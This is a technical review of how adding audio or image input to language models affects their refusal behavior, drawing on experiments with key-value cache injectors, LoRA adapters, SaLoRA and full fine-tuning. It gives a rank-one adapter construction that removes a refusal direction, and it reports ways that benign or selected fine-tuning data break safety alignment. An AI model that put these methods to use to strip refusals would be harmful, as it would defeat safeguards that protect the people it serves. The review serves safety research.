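*Symbiotic Architecture for Post-Hoc Audio Extension of Frozen Language Models* (Kubo, Sun and Tang, Sakana AI, September 2026) adds audio input without inserting new layers into the backbone. It uses the *key-value cache*, the memory in which a language model stores the keys and values of the positions it has already processed. Normally the backbone fills this cache itself, one layer at a time. In this design, a separate network called the injector converts a recording into keys and values for every layer and writes them directly into the cache. The audio never passes through the backbone's layers as a sequence of vectors, and it affects the model only when later text positions attend to the stored entries.

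This changes the computation differently from a gated layer. Let s be the share of its attention that a text position gives to the sound entries in some layer. The result of the attention step is then

o = (1 − s) · o_text + s · o_sound,

where o_text and o_sound are the weighted averages over the text entries and the sound entries. With no recording in the cache, s = 0 and the backbone computes exactly what it always did. With a recording and s = 0.3, the position receives 70% of the usual text contribution plus something new. A gated cross-attention layer adds image information to the residual stream but leaves the text positions' attention to one another intact within each frozen attention step. Injected sound competes with the text for attention, so a long recording could weaken the influence of harmful typed words even if the recording itself is harmless. The size of that effect on refusal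 is an open question.

The design also has no gate that starts at zero, so only the empty cache protects typed requests. Kubo and colleagues instead scaled the injector's initial outputs to resemble the backbone's own keys and values, because audio entries that attracted little attention would have given the injector too little signal to learn from.

The researchers compared three ways of adding sound to Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. The first used a simple projection into a frozen backbone, the second used the injector, and the third trained a low-rank adapter in the backbone.

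| Method | Words wrong in clear speech | Questions about sounds answered wrongly | Sound scenes misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection, frozen backbone | 2.33% | 62.6% | 52.9% |
| Injector, frozen backbone | 2.07% | 47.1% | 41.7% |
| Low-rank adapter | 2.26% | 45.4% | 32.7% |

The injector was slightly better than the adapter at transcribing clear speech and almost as good at answering questions, but clearly worse at recognizing scenes such as a street or a restaurant. It beat the simple projection on every task, but some of that advantage may come from its size, since it is a much deeper network.

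The differences on text were far larger. The adapter lowered the backbone's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 57.8% to 2.0%, while the injector left it unchanged by construction. The comparison favors the injector, because 90% of the training mixture was speech transcription and none was text-only conversation. Switching the adapter off for typed requests would also have restored the original score. But the injector needs no such switch, and it protects the backbone's weights even while the model is handling sound.

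Kubo and colleagues did not test refusal. The design guarantees that, without a recording, the model refuses exactly the same typed requests as Qwen3-0.6B. This guarantee doesn't extend to spoken requests, because the injector's entries may differ from any the backbone produced during safety training. Training the injector mostly on transcription may also lead the model to transcribe a harmful request or comply with it.

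Training on the backbone's own answers probably helped DiVA refuse spoken requests, and it might help here too. Meta trained Llama 3's speech adapter partly on the language model's answers to transcripts of recordings. An injector could learn from the same kind of data without any change to the backbone.

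## Adding low-rank adapters to the model's weights

A low-rank adapter protects the model's learned safety behavior less than a frozen backbone does. The original weights stay unchanged in storage, but the model computes with modified weights while the adapter is on.

### What an adapter can change

With an adapter, a layer that used the weight matrix W computes with

W′ = W + BA.

If W is a 4096 × 4096 matrix, it contains 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, B is 4096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4096, so together they contain 65,536 weights, or 0.39% as many. Training usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model at first gives exactly the same answers as the backbone. Like Flamingo's gates, this initialization protects the old behavior only at the start of training.

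For an input x, the product Ax consists of eight numbers, and the adapter's output is the sum of B's eight columns weighted by those numbers. The adapter can therefore respond to at most eight directions in the input and move the output along at most eight directions. The rank doesn't limit which directions the adapter learns or how far the output moves, since the numbers in A and B can be any size.

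One direction can be enough to stop a model from refusing. Let r be a refusal direction of length 1, and set B = −r and A = rᵀW. The layer's output is then

W′x = Wx − r(r·Wx),

which has no component along r. This adapter has rank one and only 8,192 numbers. Making the same change to every matrix that writes to the residual stream, including the embedding table, would remove the refusal direction from the activations, which Arditi and colleagues found mostly stopped models from refusing. Ordinary training is unlikely to arrive at exactly this adapter, but a low rank doesn't prevent it from moving the weights partway there.

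### Switching the adapter off

If the software stores the adapter BA separately from the backbone's weights W, it can restore the backbone exactly by computing with W alone. Developers often add BA to W instead and keep only the sum. Restoring the backbone exactly then requires a saved copy of W, because subtracting BA from the sum can leave small rounding errors.

A developer who extends a model to images could switch the adapter on only when a conversation contains an image, so that the backbone alone would answer text-only conversations. As with a projector, this protection would end once a conversation contained an image. Leaving the adapter on for all text can damage the model's text abilities, as Kubo and colleagues found when their sound adapter ruined the model's written mathematics.

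### Whether adapters forget less

Much of adapters' reputation for preserving old skills comes from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman and colleagues, 2024). In its experiments, models trained on programming or mathematics with adapters learned less than fully fine-tuned models but also lost less of their earlier abilities. The study compared the methods at the learning rate that worked best for the new task.

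In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) repeated the comparison over a range of learning rates. With GPT-2, a small language model, every adapter checkpoint had a fully fine-tuned counterpart that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Full fine-tuning also gave the better trade-off between learning and forgetting when they trained Llama-2-7B on mathematics, provided they used the same optimizer as in pretraining. When they kept only the learning rate that was best for the new task, they reproduced the 2024 result. Much of the adapters' advantage therefore seems to come from changing the model less, which a lower learning rate can also achieve. In the GPT-2 experiments, higher-rank adapters generally had the better trade-off, which is hard to explain if low rank itself protects old skills.

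Two other studies also found little or no advantage for adapters. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B learned 193 new answers to medical exam questions with an adapter and 191 with full fine-tuning. It lost 50.4% of the answers it had known before with the adapter, and 46.5% with full fine-tuning. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) reports comparable forgetting with both methods when models learn to translate.

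The clearest result in favor of adapters comes from BERT, an older and much smaller language model. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained it on several tasks in turn and measured average forgetting of 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with an adapter. But the fully fine-tuned model finished with higher average accuracy, 64.5% compared with 59.5%, evidently because its additional learning outweighed its forgetting.

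LoRA compares well with other methods that train few weights. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) tested six such methods in twelve settings, and LoRA caused the least forgetting in nine. All of these studies measured knowledge and skills, though, and a model may lose its refusal behavior more easily.

### Refusal after training on harmless data

Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, trained adapters on Alpaca's ordinary instructions and then tested whether the models refused harmful requests from the standard AdvBench collection. Their own version of the adapter, also called SaLoRA, adds a constraint meant to protect refusal. The table shows the share of answers that a safety classifier labeled unsafe.

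| Model | Before training | LoRA, rank 16 | LoRA, rank 32 | SaLoRA, rank 16 | SaLoRA, rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 Chat 7B | 0.0% | 23.7% | 31.7% | 3.5% | 4.4% |
| Llama-2 Chat 13B | 0.0% | 15.7% | 13.8% | 2.9% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.4% | 11.7% | 8.7% | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 47.8% | 82.5% | 71.7% | 31.7% | 36.5% |

DoRA and PiSSA, two popular variants of LoRA, also weakened refusal in all four models. The training data made a large difference. After plain LoRA training on commonsense questions instead of Alpaca, Llama-2 Chat 7B gave unsafe answers only 5.8% to 8.5% of the time.

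To build the constraint, the researchers ran about 300 harmful requests with safe answers through the original model. For each weight matrix, they recorded the outputs and extracted the 32 main directions, which form the columns of a matrix U. They then placed a fixed matrix C in front of the adapter:

C = I − UUᵀ, so that the adapter adds CBAx to the output.

Multiplying by C removes the part of the adapter's output that lies along the 32 directions. With two dimensions and a single protected direction (1, 0), an adapter output of (3, 4) would become (0, 4). Because multiplying by C also blocks some useful changes, the researchers started B and A from directions that matter for the new task, instead of from zeros and random numbers. They subtracted the starting value of CBA from W so the model still began with its old behavior. Without this starting point, SaLoRA learned the commonsense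 tasks less well than plain LoRA.

The constraint protects each matrix's output only against that matrix's own adapter. Adapters in earlier layers can still change the input x, and therefore the part of Wx along the protected directions. The test also favored the method, because the requests used to build the constraint came from the same collection as the test requests. In Mistral, SaLoRA did more than preserve the original behavior. It reduced unsafe answers below the original 47.8%, so the model became more cautious, and it may have become more cautious with harmless requests too.

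*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested SaLoRA again. When harmful examples made up 5% of the training data, attack success was 84% for a Llama model and 88% for a Qwen model, slightly below the 94% to 96% with plain LoRA. But adapter training doesn't always weaken refusal. With benign data, plain LoRA raised the Llama model's refusal rate from 82% to 95%, and SaLoRA raised it to 99%.

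*Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) likewise found no consistent effect on safety across several methods that train few weights. LoRA often improved safety slightly. P-Tuning, which trains input vectors and leaves the model's weights unchanged, made it worse in all 11 categories of harm. A projector also supplies trained input vectors to a frozen language model, which is another reason to test refusal even when the language model's weights haven't changed.

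### Adapters and full fine-tuning compared

The most useful comparison for refusal comes from Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They trained two models with both methods on the same three datasets of harmless instructions. Each run had 200 training steps and 1,600 examples, and the researchers repeated it three times with different random seeds. They used 288 harmful test requests and the same judge throughout. Averaged over the three runs, attack success was:

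| Model and training data | Before training | Adapter, rank 16 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 0.7% | 46.9% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 0.7% | 45.2% | 68.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Code-Alpaca | 0.7% | 38.9% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 3.1% | 25.6% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | 3.1% | 28.3% | 46.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, Code-Alpaca | 3.1% | 28.4% | 62.1% |

Adapters preserved more refusal in every row, but they still did a great deal of damage. In two runs that differed only in the random seed, attacks on Llama after adapter training on Alpaca succeeded 34.4% and 59.0% of the time. The differences between ranks 16 and 32 in the SaLoRA experiments are smaller than this gap, so they may be due to chance.

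Training on narrower tasks was mostly harmless. The success rate of attacks against Llama stayed between 0.3% and 1.4% after adapter training on school mathematics problems or medical exam questions. But the same mathematics data raised the rate for OLMo-2-13B from 1.0% to between 24% and 36%, so developers can't assume a dataset that was safe for one model will be safe for another.

The comparison matches the data and the number of steps, but not how much the models learned. Full fine-tuning could change all the weights, while the adapters changed only the attention matrices, at a learning rate ten times as high. The fully fine-tuned models also gave less fluent answers, which suggests that training had disturbed them more in general. Guo and colleagues did not match the amount of learning either. They found a much larger advantage for adapters after 100 examples than after 5,000.

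A fair test would train both methods at many learning rates and compare refusal between models that perform equally well on the new task, as Liu, Wang and Zhang did for general knowledge. Until then, the evidence suggests only that adapters usually reduce refusal less than full fine-tuning does at the settings people commonly use. These experiments also involved only text, and an adapter that teaches a model to use images must learn much more than one that adjusts the style of its answers.

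### Fine-tuning models that already accept sound

The evidence on adapters and audio comes from models that could already process speech. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) trained three such models further on harmless recordings. Their results apply to customers adapting an audio model to a new purpose, and don't show how much the original extension to audio had reduced refusals.

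The researchers froze the audio encoders of Kimi-Audio, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni and used an adapter to change each model's backbone. The main training set consisted of about 6,000 spoken factual questions in 11 English accents. The researchers trained on random samples of it, and also on the questions closest to harmful requests according to various encoders. Some of these encoders compared the words and others the sound of the voice. The researchers then tested the models on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, spoken in a synthetic voice.

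| Model | Attack success before | After random samples of 25%, 50% and 75% | Highest after selected samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.62% | 5.38%, 2.88%, 32.69% | 87.12% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69% | 13.85%, 18.27%, 24.62% | 32.12% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19% | 5.19%, 12.31%, 10.96% | 37.69% |

The rise from 4.62% to 87.12% came from the quarter of questions whose transcripts were most similar to harmful requests. The similarity isn't obvious to a person reading or listening. One encoder placed a question about when the polio vaccine was developed close to a request for help hacking a company.

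The last column somewhat exaggerates the effect of selection because it shows the highest of nine or twelve results per model. For Kimi-Audio, the effect is still clear at the 25% sample size, where all four ways of selecting questions led to attack success rates of at least 33%, compared with 5.38% for the random sample. In Audio Flamingo 3, random questions did about as much damage as those selected with the model's own encoder.

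The 87% result is also fragile. Attack success was 27.50% when the researchers trained on the closest half of the questions instead of the closest quarter. When they used the closest quarter but added noise to the recordings, it was 0.96% with café noise and 18.46% with traffic noise. Choosing the questions *least* similar to harmful requests kept attack success below its starting level in Audio Flamingo 3, but didn't reliably protect the other two models.

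A system prompt telling the models to refuse harmful requests worked better, reducing the attack success rate on AdvBench to between 0% and 0.58% in three badly affected models, one of each kind. The models could evidently still refuse when told to, but such a prompt may also make them refuse harmless requests.

#### Training on recordings and on transcripts

The researchers also trained two of the models on written transcripts of the same questions, with the same adapter settings and the same number of steps. With the closest quarter of the questions, attack success changed as follows:

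| Model | Before training | After training on recordings | After training on transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69% | 20.19% | 2.12% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19% | 9.42% | 16.35% |

Training Audio Flamingo 3 on spoken questions weakened its refusal, while training it on the same questions as text strengthened it. Roh and colleagues think this happens because the projector moves sound into a region of the backbone's input space far from text. Qwen2.5-Omni passes the encoder's output on with less change, so training it on text might affect its responses to speech more directly. The explanation is plausible, but a comparison of two models that differ in many ways can't establish it.

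All the test requests were spoken. An adapter trained on transcripts could protect the model's refusal of spoken requests but weaken its refusal of typed ones, or the reverse. A developer would have to test the model on typed requests as well to learn how an adapter affects retention of safety behavior.

### Recognizing harm without refusing

Roh and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models still recognize harmful requests but no longer refuse them. In the late layers of Audio Flamingo 3, the average position along a refusal direction fell from about 186 before training to 34 after training on the closest quarter of the recordings. After training on the closest three quarters, it was 8.

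These measurements show a weaker refusal signal, but not that the model still recognizes harmful requests. Freezing the encoder ensures only that the backbone receives the same input as before, and the adapter may have changed how the backbone interprets it. The evidence for Qwen2.5-Omni is even weaker because the researchers computed its refusal direction by comparing requests the original model had refused with those it had answered, and it had answered only one.

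Cao and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell harmful text requests from harmless ones in eight original models. They then applied the same probes, without retraining them, to 138 fine-tuned versions of those models. They read the activations at the last token of the request and at the last token before the answer begins.

At the end of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before fine-tuning in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, the separation shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions whose refusal had weakened, compared with 87% in the others. It shrank most for the requests that a model went on to answer. Fine-tuning thus preserved the information about harm but changed the state from which the model starts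 its answer, which is also where refusal depends most on a few words.

This contradicts a claim in the audio study that fine-tuning a text model destroys recognition along with refusal. It also casts doubt on the explanation in *SaLoRA* that refusals are lost because of changes in how the model represents harmful requests. In that study, a probe became more than 10 percentage points less accurate after adapter training. However, the probe classified requests together with their answers and averaged activations over many positions, so it couldn't show where the change had occurred.

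A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. The probes were also less reliable on requests from unfamiliar collections. On those requests, the versions with weakened refusal kept a median of 84% of the original separation, measured at the end of the request. Recognition of harmful images may be weak from the start, because many harmful pictures produce a weaker signal than the same request in words. A repair that reconnects recognition to refusal would therefore help less with images.

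### Rank and harmful training data

Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, varied the rank of adapters in Gemma 3 4B, a model that accepts images and text. They trained it on 1,500 photographs of faces paired with questions and racist answers to test whether the resulting behavior would spread to unrelated subjects.

Training with low-rank adapters made the model's answers more misaligned, especially at higher ranks. A second model scored answers to ordinary questions from 0 to 100, where 100 is the most misaligned, and only the worst of three answers to each question counted. On questions about images, the average score rose from 1.4 before training to about 39 at rank 8 and 71 at rank 128. Doubling the rank to 256 added less than one point. On text questions, the average was 1.2 at rank 8 and 41 at rank 128. The rank 8 figure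 for images may be unreliable, because the paper gives the same value, 39.12 ± 1.51, for a different experiment in which 10% of the data was harmful.

A developer who tested the rank-8 model only on text would have found almost nothing wrong with it. The training examples all contained images, so the model may have learned to behave badly mainly when an image is present. The two tests also asked different questions, which could explain part of the gap between 71 and 41.

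The study provides little evidence about whether low rank preserves refusal during an ordinary extension, because the harmful behavior was itself the new task, and adapters with more capacity learned it better. A higher rank probably also moved the weights further, as well as adding directions. For an adapter of rank r, BA is a sum of r rank-one matrices, and the researchers used the same learning rate and scaling for every rank.

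Rank has shown no consistent effect on refusal in language models trained on benign data. In the SaLoRA experiments, raising the rank from 16 to 32 made Llama-2 Chat 7B less safe but the other three models slightly safer. *SPQR* (2025) found that higher ranks weakened safety more after benign training, but it studied text-to-image models.

### Adding safety through an adapter

Developers can also use an adapter to *add* refusal. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, trained three chat models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

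| Training | Jailbreak success | General knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.30% | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| Adapter | 0.45% | 53.5% | 45.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.05% | 9.3% | 32.6% |

The fully fine-tuned model scored far below chance on general knowledge. The researchers read some of its answers and found that it often refused harmless requests, so it may have kept more knowledge than its score indicates. The adapter achieved nearly the same safety with little loss of other abilities in Llama and Qwen2.5, though Mistral's knowledge score fell by about 6%.

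Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used low-rank adapters to fine-tune three models for safety after the models had been trained to reason at length. Rank-one adapters made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, and the models' reasoning performance stayed close to its original level.

These experiments added safety while preserving knowledge and reasoning. The results don't carry over to extensions, which have to add a complex new skill while preserving safety. If adding a rank-one matrix BA is enough to make a model refuse, then subtracting it, which is also a rank-one change, removes the refusals. Low-rank updates may therefore remove safety behavior as easily as they add it.

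Xue and Mirzasoleiman's own theory points the same way. In a simplified linear model, they show that an adapter with enough rank for the new task raises the loss on the old one by at most about

C × (extra rank) / (dimension of the old skill),

where C is the loss of a model that always outputs zero, the extra rank is the amount beyond what the new task needs, and the dimension measures over how many directions the old skill is spread. With one extra rank, the limit is 0.8% of C if the old skill has a dimension of 118.5, but 83% if it has a dimension of 1.2. Reasoning plausibly resembles the first case. Refusal, which depends on only a few directions, looks more like the second. An adapter with too *little* rank avoids this cost but can learn only part of the new task.

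The theory assumes that the old and new skills use entirely separate inputs, which is unrealistic for a chat model, but one experiment fits the theory. When researchers added safety to Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that does not reason at length, adapters no longer gave a good trade-off between safety and following instructions. The researchers suggest that following instructions is a simpler skill than reasoning and therefore easier to damage.

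If extending a model weakens its refusals, a developer could still train a safety adapter afterward to repair them. Mou and colleagues trained three adapters in succession on new types of jailbreak, and the success rate of jailbreaks against Llama fell with each one, from 18.3% to 1.5% overall. They trained and tested only on text, so it is still unknown whether such an adapter would also make a model refuse harmful requests in pictures or speech.

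## Fine-tuning the whole model

Full fine-tuning removes the limits that a low-rank adapter places on changes to the backbone. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee and colleagues write that many early vision-language models kept the language model frozen but did less well on images, so it later became common to train the language model too.

### The two-stage recipe

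The usual recipe comes from LLaVA-1.5. Let θ stand for the backbone's weights and φ for the projector's. For an image x, a question q and a good answer a, the training loss in both stages is

−log p(a | x, q; θ, φ),

and the stages differ in which weights may change to reduce it.

| Stage | Training data | Encoder | Projector φ | Backbone θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Images paired with text | Frozen | Trained | Frozen |
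| Visual instruction tuning | Conversations about images | Frozen | Trained | Trained |

"Alignment" here means matching image vectors to text, not alignment with values. The projector starts with random weights, so its first outputs are noise. Training it alone first keeps the backbone from adapting to that noise.

After the first stage, the model still answers typed requests exactly as the backbone does, because θ has not changed. Any loss of learned safety behavior must therefore happen in the second stage. According to the second-order account, even updates that start out harmless can bend toward the directions that refusal depends on.

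The second stage is short for language model training. In Lee and colleagues' version, it ran for about 10,000 steps of 64 examples each, or roughly 640,000 examples seen once. The whole extension took about six hours on four GPUs.

### What the recipe did to Llama-2 Chat

Lee and colleagues applied this recipe to Llama-2 Chat 7B after filtering harmful text and images out of the training data. The first three rows of results show attack success rates.

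| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SorryBench, harmful typed requests | 6.5% | 26.2% |
| WildJailbreak, harmful requests disguised with jailbreak tactics | 10.9% | 58.1% |
| Average for text | 10.4% | 54.4% |
| Average attack success on three image tests | Not applicable | 96.2% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | 68.0% | 19.6% |
| Average score on seven tests of general ability | 51.4% | 51.4% |

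WildJailbreak evidently makes up almost nine-tenths of the text average and SorryBench the rest, so the average of 54.4% mostly measures resistance to jailbreaks. On SorryBench's requests, the extended model gave harmful answers about a quarter of the time, which is still four times the original rate.

The overall ability score did not change, but scores on individual tests did. The model gained 2.9 points on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, and lost 2.0 on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, 1.7 on a multilingual test and 1.5 on school mathematics. The paper's conclusion that these abilities did not decline is slightly too generous, but the changes are tiny compared with a 44-point rise in attack success.

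The same classifier, Llama Guard 3, filtered the training text and judged the answers. If it misses some kind of harm, examples of that harm could have stayed in the training data, but it would also have missed the same harm in the answers. Using one classifier for both is therefore unlikely to have created the measured rise.

#### Other backbones and models

In the appendix, Lee and colleagues repeat the experiment with Vicuna 7B, another model built on Llama 2. Attack success on text rose from 11.6% to 58.7%, almost the same increase as in Llama-2 Chat, but refusal of harmless XSTest prompts fell only from 27.3% to 25.3%. A general drop in readiness to refuse could explain part of the rise in attack success in Llama-2 Chat, but it doesn't fit the Vicuna results.

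More training of the same kind did not increase the damage. When the researchers trained the extended Vicuna further on conversations about images, from a dataset of about 46,000, attack success fell from 58.7% to 57.6% on text and from 97.3% to 93.1% on images.

They also tested some finished models from other developers. Phi-3-Vision had an attack success rate of 85.5% on text, MiniCPM-V-2.6 had 56.1% and LLaVA-NeXT 8B had 55.8%. The paper calls this evidence that safety degradation is a general problem, but it gives no scores for these models' backbones, so the results show that the models were unsafe but not whether the extension made them so. A fourth entry, for LLaVA-1.5, has exactly the same scores as the researchers' own extended Vicuna, so it provides no additional evidence.

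The paper also calls the loss of safety "inevitable" even with filtered data, but tests on two backbones with the same architecture, extended with one recipe, can't establish that. The training data may matter too. Pantazopoulos and colleagues describe LLaVA's data as a mix of conversations about images and ordinary text conversations, and believe its developers made no effort to include refusals of malicious requests. If so, some of the damage could come from the text conversations. Guo and colleagues needed only 100 harmless text examples to break refusal in a newer Llama model.

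### Which layers matter for refusal

Llama-2 Chat 7B has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. An earlier study of text-only models found that layers 6 to 14 are especially important for recognizing and refusing malicious requests. Lee and colleagues tested whether changes in these "safety layers" explain the loss of refusal, first by observing the layers and then by freezing them.

#### Comparing activations

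The researchers gave harmful questions to the original and extended models and compared their activations at the last position in each layer. The cosine similarity was close to 1 in the first layers, about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14 and about 0.2 in the deepest layers. The similarity in the safety layers was already fairly low at the first checkpoint, after 400 steps, and kept falling as training continued.

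This is only a weak correlation. Each layer works on the output of the layers before it, so differences build up with depth even if training changes every layer equally. Other layers changed more than the safety layers did. The comparison also used only harmful questions, so activations for harmless questions may have changed just as much.

#### Freezing some of the layers

The better test is an intervention. The researchers repeated the second stage with some of the backbone's layers frozen.

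| Frozen layers | Attack success on text | Attack success on images | Harmless prompts refused | Score on image tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 97.3% | 25.1% | 64.3% |
| 0 to 5 | 65.3% | 98.4% | 21.3% | 65.1% |
| 6 to 14 | 41.3% | 91.5% | 27.4% | 65.2% |
| 15 to 31 | 61.6% | 97.9% | 26.1% | 48.3% |

Freezing layers 6 to 14 lowered attack success on text by 17 points without hurting performance on images. Without freezing, attack success rose from the backbone's 10.4% to 58.6%, so freezing prevented a little over a third of the increase. The true benefit may be smaller, because the unfrozen model's rate is 54.4% in the main results, a difference the paper does not explain. Using that figure, the reduction is 13 points. The same intervention in Vicuna lowered attack success by 11 points, from 58.7% to 47.6%.

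Freezing any other block did not help, and text attacks succeeded slightly more often than with no freezing, possibly because the remaining layers had to learn the whole task. With layers 0 to 5 frozen, for example, training may have changed layers 6 to 14 more than usual, though the researchers did not measure this. Freezing layers 15 to 31 also lowered the image score by 16 points, so the later layers evidently need to change for the model to use images well.

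These results are evidence against the idea that safety depends mainly on how many weights training changes. Layers 15 to 31 make up more than half of the network, yet freezing them preserved less refusal than freezing nine layers in the middle. The results are also evidence against Guo and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning damages refusal in the last layers. If the last 17 layers keep their original weights and the model still stops refusing, changes in earlier layers must be enough to cause the loss.

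The experiment supports a causal role for layers 6 to 14, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Each setting seems to have been run only once. In Cao and colleagues' experiments with adapters, changing only the random seed could shift attack success by about 25 points. The result for Vicuna makes chance a less likely explanation. The blocks also differ in length, so a fairer control would have frozen other sets of nine layers.

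More recent work also links refusal to the middle layers of the network. Li and colleagues searched ten vision-language models for safety neurons, which are individual internal values that drive refusal. They found between 48 and 130 in each model, less than 0.01% of the total. In the five models whose layers they mapped, most of these neurons were in the middle layers. Replacing the neurons' values with their averages for harmless requests lowered refusal of harmful typed requests by 9 to 33 percentage points. The study examined finished models, so it does not show whether extending the models had changed these neurons.

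#### Why freezing helped so little on images

With layers 6 to 14 frozen, attacks through images still succeeded 91.5% of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest that the safety knowledge in these layers is mostly about text. Freezing them would then preserve the response to harmful text without extending it to harmful images. The input to these layers can also change, since training still alters layers 0 to 5 and the projector.

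Li and colleagues ran a similar search for neurons that drive refusal of harmful images. They found at most nine per model, and changing them had little consistent effect on new images. But changing the text neurons reduced refusal of harmful images paired with a neutral typed instruction by about 20 points on average. The models thus seem to refuse harmful images partly through the same mechanism they use for text. Freezing can protect that mechanism but helps little if an image does not activate it.

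The paper's other remedies, adding safety examples and averaging the weights of two models, reduced attack success on images far more than freezing did.

### An early comparison of three pairs

Before this controlled experiment, Pantazopoulos and colleagues had compared three finished vision-language models with the language models they were built on. From an existing dataset, they took four jailbreak prompts and 40 harmful questions on eight subjects. They combined each question with each prompt to make another 160 requests. The language models answered all 200 requests once, and the vision-language models answered them once with a related picture and once with a blank image. The researchers labeled all 1,800 answers by hand.

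LLaVA had the largest increase over its backbone, but the 6-point increase on plain questions is only two or three answers out of 40. The 27.5-point increase with jailbreak prompts is 44 answers out of 160, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The labels were also somewhat subjective. When several people labeled the same 100 answers, their agreement was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

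The researchers chose models that connect vision to language in different ways, but the results may not be a reliable comparison of architectures.

| Extended model | Backbone | Encoder after the projector stage |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Vicuna 13B | Frozen |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | Qwen-Chat 7B | Trained, then frozen again for the last stage |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | InternLM2-Chat 7B | Trained |

All three started with a stage that trained only the connection between vision and language. LLaVA-1.5 then used full fine-tuning, as described above. For the other two, the paper specifies what happened to the encoder but omits the most important fact for retaining safety behavior, which is which of the language model's weights changed.

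Even with that information, three pairs would provide little evidence about architecture. They also differ in backbone, size and training data, so LLaVA's larger increase could come from any of these. The comparison is early evidence that extended models can be less safe than their backbones, but it isn't enough to rank the ways of connecting an image encoder to a language model.

### Ability scores are a poor guide to safety

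A developer who tested only general ability would have found nothing wrong with Lee and colleagues' extended model. Finished models also vary widely, as Zhu and colleagues' six pairs showed.

The most detailed evidence that safety changes unevenly comes from extending models to new languages. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) created 1,000 harmless English examples and translated them into eight other languages. They fine-tuned six small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models on each version, with three random seeds. Including extra runs with other settings, they evaluated 357 models. They trained low-rank adapters rather than whole models and used only text, so the study is only indirect evidence about full fine-tuning for images.

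The researchers tested the models on 440 harmful requests from SorryBench. These are the shares of English requests that the three smallest models answered:

| Model | Before training | After English data | After Portuguese data | After Hindi data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

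The same harmless content made Gemma far less safe and Llama somewhat less safe. Qwen answered fewer harmful requests, but it also answered fewer harmless ones, so it was probably just getting worse in general.

The language of the test mattered too. After training on Hindi, Llama answered more harmful requests in English but fewer in Hindi, where its rate fell from 23.0% to 13.7%. After training on English, the larger Gemma-3-4B answered about as many harmful English requests as before, but after training on Portuguese, it answered four times as many harmful Portuguese requests. A developer who tested only in English would have missed this increase, just as one who tests only typed requests can miss a failure on images.

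Scores on a shortened version of the multiple-choice exam MMLU did not predict these changes. In Gemma-3-1B, models with better scores tended to answer more harmful requests. In Llama-3.2-1B, compliance with such requests rose as scores fell, and in most of the other models it generally fell while scores held steady or rose. Noise in the shortened test could hide a weak relationship, but noise alone wouldn't explain such large differences in safety between models with similar scores.

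The size of the internal change was no better a guide to how much safety a model lost. Hawkins and colleagues measured how far training shifted the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in each model's activations. In five of the six models, English data caused the largest shift, yet the versions trained on it often stayed closest to the original model's compliance rate. This is another reason to be cautious about Lee and colleagues' similarity scores, since a large change in activations need not mean a large loss of safety.

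Training settings also affected safety. When the researchers scaled the adapter's effect down to a quarter, the Gemma model trained on Portuguese answered 36.8% of harmful English requests instead of 72.0%. A few runs on larger models, with 8 to 14 billion weights, gave similarly mixed results. Llama became less safe, with a larger decline after training on English data than on Hindi data, while the Qwen models answered fewer harmful requests.

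### Models with safety training after the extension

Lee and colleagues' figure of 54.4% is for a model immediately after its extension. Developers now usually train a model further before releasing it. For instance, Yang and colleagues report that Qwen3-VL's training ended with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, including a stage meant to match human preferences. Such a stage can restore refusals, though it may not focus on safety.

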